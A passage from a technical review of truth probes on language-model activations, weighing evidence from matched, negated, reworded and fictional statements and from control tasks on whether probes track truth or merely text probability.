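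The largest drop was on animals, the topic that includes the zebra sentence. With only 116 sentences, an accuracy of 0.584 is within the range expected from guessing. For OPT-6.7b, the best average on the same five topics fell from 0.72 to 0.65. At layer 16 of that model, the probe trained on the original data scored 0.38 on the matched animal sentences. A probe that follows probability would score below 0.5 if the false sentences were more probable than the true ones, but this result comes from one topic with 114 sentences.

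The matching also removes many facts, leaving 1,570 sentences for Llama 2-7b and 1,602 for OPT-6.7b, compared with 6,084 in the original dataset. Step 3 discards every fact whose true sentence has a middling or high perplexity compared with the alternatives. The matched data therefore include familiar-sounding falsehoods but not obscure truths, which can also separate truth from typicality. The step affects some properties more than others. For example, an element's standard state has only three candidates (solid, liquid and gas), and 10% of three is less than one sentence.

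Servedio and colleagues discarded these facts because they wanted to test only facts that the model knows, and they treated low perplexity as a sign of knowledge. They acknowledge that this sign is unreliable, since models often assign similar perplexities to sentences they have and haven't seen. Discarding these facts also limits the result to facts that the model already rates as probable. Among those, a probe can separate the truth from falsehoods that are about equally probable. The experiment provides no evidence either way about facts that the model rates as improbable.

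They also noticed that the models gave some values a low perplexity whatever the subject was. Those values will recur in the false statements, so a classifier can use wording alone to help identify false statements.

### The model's own wrong answers

A model's own answers are another source of plausible falsehoods. Servedio and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions from quiz websites, and asked each model each question ten times. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with the reference answers. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, then trained and tested probes on those answers, holding out one website at a time for testing.

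Probe accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b averaged 0.59 across 14 websites, ranging from 0.54 to 0.65. At the best layers of OPT-6.7b, it averaged 0.58. Choosing a better cutoff did not help, and results on two other sets of questions were similar. These accuracies are well below the 0.77 on the matched statements. This test is also much closer to the conditions where one would want to use a lie or hallucination detector.

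The choice of questions probably explains some of the fall. It excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so 0.59 is not an estimate of how well a probe does on a model's answers in general. Servedio and colleagues interpret a mixture of right and wrong answers as knowledge combined with a tendency to hallucinate. But a model choosing between two candidates that it rated about equally would also produce such a mixture. Its activations might then contain no fact for the probe to find, and low accuracy would be the correct result.

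### Adding a "not"

Researchers can go further than matching by using negation to make truth and probability negatively correlated. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets from two templates, one placing a city in a country and one giving the English meaning of a Spanish word, and then added "not" to each statement. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false.

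The table shows how strongly a statement's truth correlated with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The last column converts each correlation into the approximate AUC that log-probability would have as a truth score. This conversion assumes that there are equal numbers of true and false statements, and that the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Template | Correlation | Approximate AUC |
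|---|---|---|
| The city of … is in … | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| The Spanish word … means … | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| The city of … is not in … | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| The Spanish word … does not mean … | −0.89 | below 0.01 |

On the first two datasets, surprisal separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. This is much better than the AUC of 0.72 that Srey and colleagues found for English statements, probably because Marks and Tegmark chose facts that their models were very likely to know. No probe could do much better than surprisal on these two datasets. The negated datasets are far more informative, because a probe that tracked probability would do worse than guessing on them.

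Levinstein and Herrmann had already tested Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe on negation. They trained probes on late layers of LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters) using only affirmative statements, then tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained ten probes for each combination of layer and test set and reported the best.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
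|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated facts | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated facts, after training that included negated company statements | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Negated companies, after training that included negated facts | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

If a probe completely ignored the word "not", it would classify each sentence as before while every label flipped, so an accuracy of 0.82 on the facts would become 0.18 on their negations. The actual accuracies of 0.37 to 0.41 lie between 0.18 and chance, so the probes were neither tracking truth nor completely ignoring the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

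They were surprised that the accuracies stayed low when they added negated statements on another topic to the training data. But for the negated facts, the training data contained about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones. Ignoring "not" would have made a probe wrong on only 3% of the examples, so learning to handle negation could have reduced the training error only slightly.

Marks and Tegmark used a more balanced mixture of statements about cities and their negations. Probability predicts truth in one half of this mixture and falsehood in the other, so a probe can't rely on it. They found that adding the negated statements improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly on negated Spanish translations. A probe trained on statements about cities had thus learned something about negation that carried over to a different topic.

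They also reported that probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", reached more than 95% accuracy on the affirmative Spanish translations. This held for the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models and for all three probing methods. The result is striking evidence of a shared representation across topics, but weaker evidence against a probability explanation, because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish dataset.

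### A control for probability itself

Marks and Tegmark also tried the reverse, training a probe on probability and testing whether it could detect truth. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens, with no prompt, and they ended each one with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Most of the text makes no factual claim. One example is the start of a programming question about Django. A probe trained to tell the two endings apart should find whatever direction in activation space separates expected from unexpected text.

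These probes were accurate on the affirmative Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent truth-relevant information beyond the plausibility of text. This seems right for the kind of plausibility in the control data, but an odd final token in a web page about knitting differs in many ways from the wrong country after a city's name. A probe for factual statements could be responding to how strongly "Paris" is associated with "France", and the control would not detect this.

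Marks and Tegmark considered this possibility and called the feature "close association". It correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. They plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about cities. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements was opposite for affirmative and negated statements, as one would expect from close association. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and eventually aligned. Model size had a similar effect. True and false statements using "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models first compute surface-level features and then more abstract ones, and that larger models get further in this progression.

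### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the negation failures more exactly in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations, but along different directions for affirmative and negated statements. The same structure appeared in models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families.

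One can write this down with two vectors. Let $t_A$ point from the average activation of false affirmative statements to that of true ones, and let $t_N$ do the same for negated statements. Half their sum and half their difference give

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N)$$

so that $t_A = t_G + t_P$ and $t_N = t_G - t_P$. The general direction $t_G$ points towards truth for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones.

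The two explanations therefore make different predictions. If the activations contained only truth, $t_A$ and $t_N$ would be the same and $t_P$ would be zero. If they contained only the association between the words, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would have similar activations, $t_N$ would be exactly opposite to $t_A$, and $t_G$ would be zero. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two components, because both help it equally.

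Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite direction. Since $t_A \cdot t_N = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, a negative cosine means that the polarity-sensitive component $t_P$ is longer than the general component $t_G$. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ have the same length, $t_P$ accounts for about 71% of the squared length of each. Most of the difference between true and false affirmative statements in this model therefore reverses under negation.

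The probe direction estimated from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked the false statement above the true one in about 92% of negated pairs. The general direction, estimated from both kinds of statement, had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements about facts that Vicidomini had held out.

The second result is hard to explain by surprisal. The general direction has to combine the association between two words with the presence or absence of "not", and that combination determines the truth of sentences this simple. It also generalises. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on both directions reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. On 52 scenarios in which a model lied after reading some context, its accuracy was about 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. When a commenter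 asked whether the general direction might be a combination of other features, the lead author agreed that they couldn't rule it out, because they could not test every kind of statement.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, offer another defence of probes against the negation test. When they both trained and tested a probe on negated statements, AUC was as high as on the originals. They concluded that the problem lies in how researchers train the probe, not in the model's activations. But association could also explain this result. In a dataset of negated statements, association predicts falsehood as reliably as it predicts truth in the affirmative originals, so a new probe can learn the opposite sign. The stronger evidence comes from training a probe on both kinds of statement together.

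Psychologists encountered the same problem with human readers. The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before. In 1983, Fischler and colleagues found that "bird" produced a small N400 at the end of the false sentence "A robin is not a bird". True denials that paired robins with an unrelated category produced a larger one. At that moment, the response reflected how closely the words were associated rather than whether the sentence was true. In 2008, Nieuwland and Kuperberg showed that this depends on whether the negation is natural. When the context gave a reason for the denial, as when a sentence mentioned proper equipment before saying that scuba diving isn't very dangerous, false endings produced the larger N400. People don't normally need to be told that a robin is not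 a vehicle, or that "nariz" doesn't mean "giraffe", so inserting "not" into templates may make models look worse at negation than they would be on ordinary denials.

### Typos, odd word order and translation

If probes depend on how typical a text is, they should do worse when the same facts appear in unusual wording. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions with candidate answers: TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MMLU (dozens of school and professional subjects).

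They altered the statements in several ways. One version had one to five random character edits, another had stray punctuation marks at intervals of 25 characters down to 5, and a third used the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have". They also machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. For each version, they trained and tested new probes on the altered text, so a low score could not be due to a mismatch between training and test data.

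On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. For each model and dataset, Haller and colleagues then plotted AUC against the average perplexity of each altered version and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that the probe does worse as the text becomes less typical. These are some of the slopes for the neural-network probe:

| Model | Azaria and Mitchell | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
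|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

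Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible in a regression on one variable if both variables are standardised in the usual way. The slopes are therefore best used to compare models, not as effect sizes. Haller and colleagues conclude that probes degrade for every model and dataset. The table supports this for the Llama models but not for Gemma-3 4B, where none of the four slopes is clearly different from zero. A probe that starts with a low AUC has less room to fall, so they excluded the smallest Llama model, which had an initial AUC of 0.59, from their comparison of model sizes.

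They also checked whether perplexity was a fair measure of how unusual a text is. The OLMo models' training data is public, so they could count how often each six-token sequence in a statement appeared in it. Across 12 versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the average count and perplexity had a correlation of −0.69. Using the counts instead of perplexity led to the same conclusion.

They interpret this to mean that a model's knowledge is tied to the surface form of the text it learned from. Another possible explanation is that the model just reads damaged text less well. Someone who knows the capital of Australia might stumble over a sentence with a stray comma every five characters, but that wouldn't mean their knowledge had become fragile. A random edit can also change the claim itself, for example by turning one atomic number into another.

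Haller and colleagues also showed the models six examples, asked them whether each statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. This score fell as well, with a slope of −0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Both explanations predict this decline, so it doesn't help choose between them. The slopes were about as steep on the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The decline therefore can't come only from facts that the model never knew, but a model could also misread a question about a familiar fact.

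Translation is the best evidence for their interpretation, because it lowered AUC without measurably raising average perplexity. A French sentence is not damaged text, so if the model predicts it well, poor reading seems less likely to explain the drop. However, perplexity is hard to compare between languages. If the tokenizer splits French words into more pieces, the later pieces of each word will be easy to predict and lower the average, as "berra" did after "Can". Machine translation also makes mistakes. One could separate the two explanations by asking each model to restore the original statement from the altered one and checking whether AUC still falls on the statements it restores correctly.

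The decline also has unclear implications for surprisal as a rival explanation. Typos raise the perplexity of true and false statements alike, and this noise would obscure any difference in surprisal between them. A probe that relied on surprisal would therefore do worse on damaged text, but so would a probe that tracked truth if the model could no longer parse the statement. Distinguishing these explanations would require the AUC of surprisal itself on each altered version. The differences between MMLU subjects do count against a simple typicality account, because subjects with lower perplexity were not more robust. Performance fell sharply on statements about US history but fell less on those about electrical engineering, which had higher perplexity to begin with.

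### Invented places and familiar fiction

The last way to separate truth from typicality is to use statements that are neither true nor false. A two-class probe has to classify these statements as one or the other. A low score for a sentence about an invented city could mean that the model represents the sentence as false or just that the sentence is unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained a probe with a third class, "neither", on 16 models. They found that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites in the activations, and that the relevant directions span a subspace of more than one dimension.

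*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used this probe to compare familiar "neither" statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with unfamiliar ones that use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A program generated these names from the letter pairs in real ones, so they look plausible. The datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

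They first trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, trained the probe again, and counted how many ordinary true statements it no longer classified as true. As a share of those it had accepted before, this is the retraction rate:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{true statements accepted before but not after}}{\text{true statements accepted before}}$$

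Measured by token probability, true statements were on average the most familiar to the models, followed by false ones, fiction and the invented names. A probe that relied only on familiarity could not put the most and least familiar statements in one class without also including everything in between. Relabelling the invented names should therefore disrupt such a probe badly.

The first version of the paper reported that relabelling unfamiliar statements flipped up to 40% of the probe's truth judgments, compared with at most 8.2% for familiar fiction. The revised version, which covers 21 models, reports much lower median retraction rates. They are below 2% for cities, below 4% for medicines and below 8% for words, whichever group changed its label. Invented names often caused at least as many retractions as fiction, but Dies and colleagues note that minor differences can change the order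 when the rates are this small. The 40% figure is therefore no longer good evidence that truth probes depend on familiarity.

The low rates are not strong evidence against it either. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can learn to accept invented names along one direction without moving the boundary between ordinary true and false statements. Only the labels changed between the two rounds of training, while the model and its activations stayed the same, so the rates measure the probe's stability, not the model's.

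The differences were much larger when Dies and colleagues put the statements into the model's input. They placed 100 statements from one group before each true statement and asked the model whether the true statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of true statements that the models had accepted before but no longer called true. The two columns for invented names differ in whether the letter pairs came from real names or fictional ones. The last column uses only claims that are correct within their fictional world.

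| Topic | Names like real ones | Names like fictional ones | All fiction | Correct within the fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Words | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Familiarity clearly affects the models' answers here, but the measure counts "neither" and "false" as the same kind of retraction. After reading a hundred claims about places it has never encountered, a model might reasonably become less willing to call the next one true, without treating it as false. The invented names may not have been new to the models either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses statements of the same kind, notes that the training data are not fully observable. It therefore treats the statements as intentionally unfamiliar claims and not as a test of what was absent from training.

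## What do control tasks and selectivity rule out?

Matched, negated and reworded statements test a probe by changing its inputs. Researchers can also keep the statements and change the labels. This usually addresses a different worry, that a flexible probe might learn the task itself instead of finding something the model has already computed.

The size of the probes makes this worry reasonable. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier has about 1.1 million weights, and they trained it on roughly 5,000 sentences. Even a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers can almost always perfectly fit any labelling of up to 4,097 statements. Testing on new statements exposes a probe that has only memorised individual statements, but not one that has memorised labels for particular words, because the same words recur in the test data.

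### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The activations came from ELMo, a language model released in 2018, and the training data contained about 40,000 sentences. Alongside the real task, they built a control task:

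1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw one random tag for each word, making each tag about as common as it is in the real task.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on new sentences.

Suppose "dog" gets the tag for adverbs and "cat" gets the tag for plural nouns. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, and knowing the tag for "dog" reveals nothing about the tag for "cat". The probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall the tag that went with it in training. For words that did not occur in training, it can only guess. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

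$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. The last three rows are for smaller versions of the same probes.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
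| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The large multilayer probes tag only 0.1 points better than the linear one, but they learn the arbitrary tags almost as well as the real ones. Their accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not consistently help.

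Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which is easier to do there.

### Is learning the task different from reading the activations?

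Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction behind control tasks. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe's average loss can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so a probe with lower loss always gives a tighter estimate. On this view, there is no reason to prefer a weaker probe.

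Their argument has an awkward consequence for probing in general. The data-processing inequality states that applying a function $c$ to the activations cannot add information about the label:

$$I(T;R) \geq I(T;c(R))$$

A model's activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does, and they contain just as much if every sentence has distinct activations. Any network that keeps sentences distinct, even an untrained one, therefore preserves all the information they carry about their truth values. Networks can still differ in how easily a probe can extract that information, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research should focus on ease of extraction.

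In place of control tasks, they proposed control functions, which alter the activations and leave the labels alone. Their control function replaces a word's activations with a vector that depends only on the word, not on its context. The gain is the information that this replacement loses:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. About 0.39 bits remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, although the inequality means the true gain cannot be. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of estimating these quantities from limited data.

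Pimentel and colleagues also questioned why a probe should lose credit for being good at memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often tagged words like "Systems" as plural proper nouns, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more flexible probe made fewer errors overall and was therefore less misleading. This is a good reply if the aim is to measure information, but less so if it is to find out which distinctions the model itself makes.

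Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting a probe's loss into three terms:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the best possible predictions $p$ given the activations. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also showed that selectivity, when measured by loss instead of accuracy, has nearly the same estimation error as the gain.

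Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment gives weaker support for treating selectivity and gain as equivalent. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based measurements of the same criterion were similarly low. But with correlations this low, choosing probes by selectivity could easily give different results from choosing them by gain.

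### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes the difficulty of learning the task. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small block without compression. They both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online codelength:

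$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the number of examples in the first block, and $S$ the number of blocks. For each example $m$ in a later block $B_j$, $q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks gives to the correct label $y_m$ from the activations $h_m$. With two labels, encoding each label in the first block takes one bit. Once the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, encoding that label takes only 0.15 bits. A pattern that the probe can learn from few examples therefore produces a short code.

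Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's context-free word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The real task had the shorter code in all ten probe settings, although accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them.

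Description length is a better measure of effort than accuracy, but it can't rule out a probe that relies on surprisal. "Low surprisal means true" is a very simple rule. If surprisal is easy to read from the activations, a probe could learn the rule from a few examples, and the description length would be short.

### Untrained networks

Another baseline is to train the probe on activations from a network with random weights, run on the same text. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but passed them through an untrained network. A linear probe on that network tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added very little, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

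The result depends heavily on which weights one randomises. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset GPT-2's parameters in *Probing via Prompting*, a multilayer probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%, still well above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag.

Li and colleagues also ran the control task on both versions of GPT-2. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which adds trained vectors to the start of the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The table gives the results in percent.

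| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity, which would normally mean that it had the greatest capacity to learn the task itself. But with the random GPT-2, it scored only 13.1% on the real tagging task, barely better than guessing the most common tag. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn a control task. If the probe's learning fully explained control accuracy, randomising the model should not have reduced that accuracy so much.

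Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations. The activations don't contain the random tags, but they can make words easier or harder to tell apart. One model can therefore have lower selectivity than another just because its activations identify words more clearly.

An untrained network is a weak baseline for truth probes because it has learned neither facts nor which text is likely. A probe that beats this baseline is using something the model learned in training, which could be facts or the likelihood of text.

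### What happens when one shuffles truth labels?

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. A probe can use a memorised tag for "dog" at test time because "dog" also occurs in the test sentences, but a statement in a truth dataset usually occurs only once. If the labels are shuffled across all the statements, the training labels contain no information about the test labels. Every probe, however flexible, should then score about 0.5 on new statements, so its selectivity is just its accuracy on the original labels minus 0.5.

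*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a three-way classification task on 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels, so the control hardly distinguished between the models. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probes video models, says that some comparisons of this kind are at chance by construction and "only verify the wiring".

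Azaria and Mitchell's shuffled-label test was more informative about memorising because they measured how well the classifier fitted its training data. One could also restore the repetition in a truth dataset, for example by labelling every statement that mentions France as true and every statement that mentions Belgium as false. High accuracy on new statements about the same countries would show that the probe can memorise labels for countries.

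An ordinary shuffle can still expose errors in the procedure, such as choosing the best of 32 layers by looking at the test data, which would raise the shuffled score above 0.5. It also shows how high a score can get by luck in a small dataset. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe on brain recordings distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUC of 0.860. Over 100 shuffles, the AUC averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114, and the p-value for the real score was 0.0099. A probe for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from another form of dementia had an AUC of 0.670 but a p-value of 0.099, so its score could well be luck.

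The same check would be useful for Servedio and colleagues' 116 matched sentences about animals. But the brain-recording study cautions that label permutation does not test for "freedom from other confounding", and surprisal is one such confound.

### Why a probe that reads surprisal is selective

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target property. This inference fails for truth because shuffling the labels breaks their link not only with truth but also with surprisal, sentence length, word choice and everything else about the statements. A probe that uses any of these will do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones.

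The accuracies in this example are invented. The surprisal threshold classifies a statement as true if its surprisal is below a cutoff.

| Classifier | Truth labels | Shuffled labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Surprisal threshold | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The threshold has the same selectivity as the probe, 0.38, without using the activations, so a probe that had only learned to read surprisal from the activations could also reach 0.38. The difference of 0.02 between the two classifiers on the truth labels is what matters in this example.

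Probes can be highly selective for statistics about text probability. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two small Pythia language models to predict five such statistics, including how common a token is and how likely it is after the previous one. They calculated these statistics from Wikipedia text, not from the models' predictions. Selectivity exceeded 1 for some statistics, which is possible because they scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of variance explained, and $R^2$ can be negative on the control task.

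Some recent studies therefore use a second control. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for both randomised labels and the strongest possible classifier built from the surface differences between the two sets of items. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that uses only short character sequences from the text. In a truth experiment, the corresponding classifier would use surprisal and serve as the baseline for conditional probing.

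### Shuffling labels within bands of surprisal

Researchers can also design the shuffle to preserve a particular confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for a token's position in a model's written reasoning. They had two models solve problems from 25 tasks step by step and saved the activations at each token. They then copied each activation vector into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained probes to predict these labels.

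Vectors from earlier in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. In one, they gave all the vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which problems had the successes. The table gives the average AUC over the 25 tasks.

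| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The scores in the last column are above 0.5 because position still predicts the labels a little after the shuffle. The probes score much higher on the real labels, which is good evidence that they use more than position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also preserves the effect of position, but by swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with nested brackets, its control probes stayed at about 0.24 accuracy, which is what position alone allows, while the real probes reached 1.000.

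The same method suggests a control for surprisal. The procedure below is an inference from Mehrafarin and Konstas's method, not an experiment they ran.

1. Compute the surprisal of every statement under the model being tested.
2. Sort the statements by surprisal and divide them into bands.
3. Shuffle the truth labels within each band, keeping training and test statements separate.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the shuffled labels and test it on the shuffled labels of the test statements.
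5. Repeat the shuffle many times and compare the scores with the score on the real labels.

Suppose 1,000 statements are divided into four bands of 250. The shares of true statements below are invented, but they give the surprisal threshold the same accuracy as before, 0.88.

| Surprisal band | Share true | Best guess | Accuracy of that guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.98 | true | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.78 | true | 0.78 |
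| Third | 0.22 | false | 0.78 |
| Highest | 0.02 | false | 0.98 |

Shuffling within a band doesn't change its share of true labels, so surprisal still predicts the labels with 0.88 accuracy. But within each band, the "true" labels are now assigned to statements at random. The next table compares a probe that reads only surprisal with the earlier 0.90 probe and a better one, assuming the control probes make full use of surprisal.

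| Probe | Real labels | Shuffled within bands | Selectivity within bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only surprisal | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Earlier example | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Better probe | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

Unlike an ordinary shuffle, this control separates the three. It also keeps every statement, whereas Servedio and colleagues' matching procedure discarded most of the original dataset.

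The number of bands matters because a single band gives an ordinary shuffle, while one statement per band moves no labels and makes the control task identical to the real one. If the bands are too wide, surprisal will still help to separate true from false statements within them, and the shuffle will destroy that link too. This can be tested by giving a classifier only surprisal and checking whether it does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. If it does, the bands are too wide.

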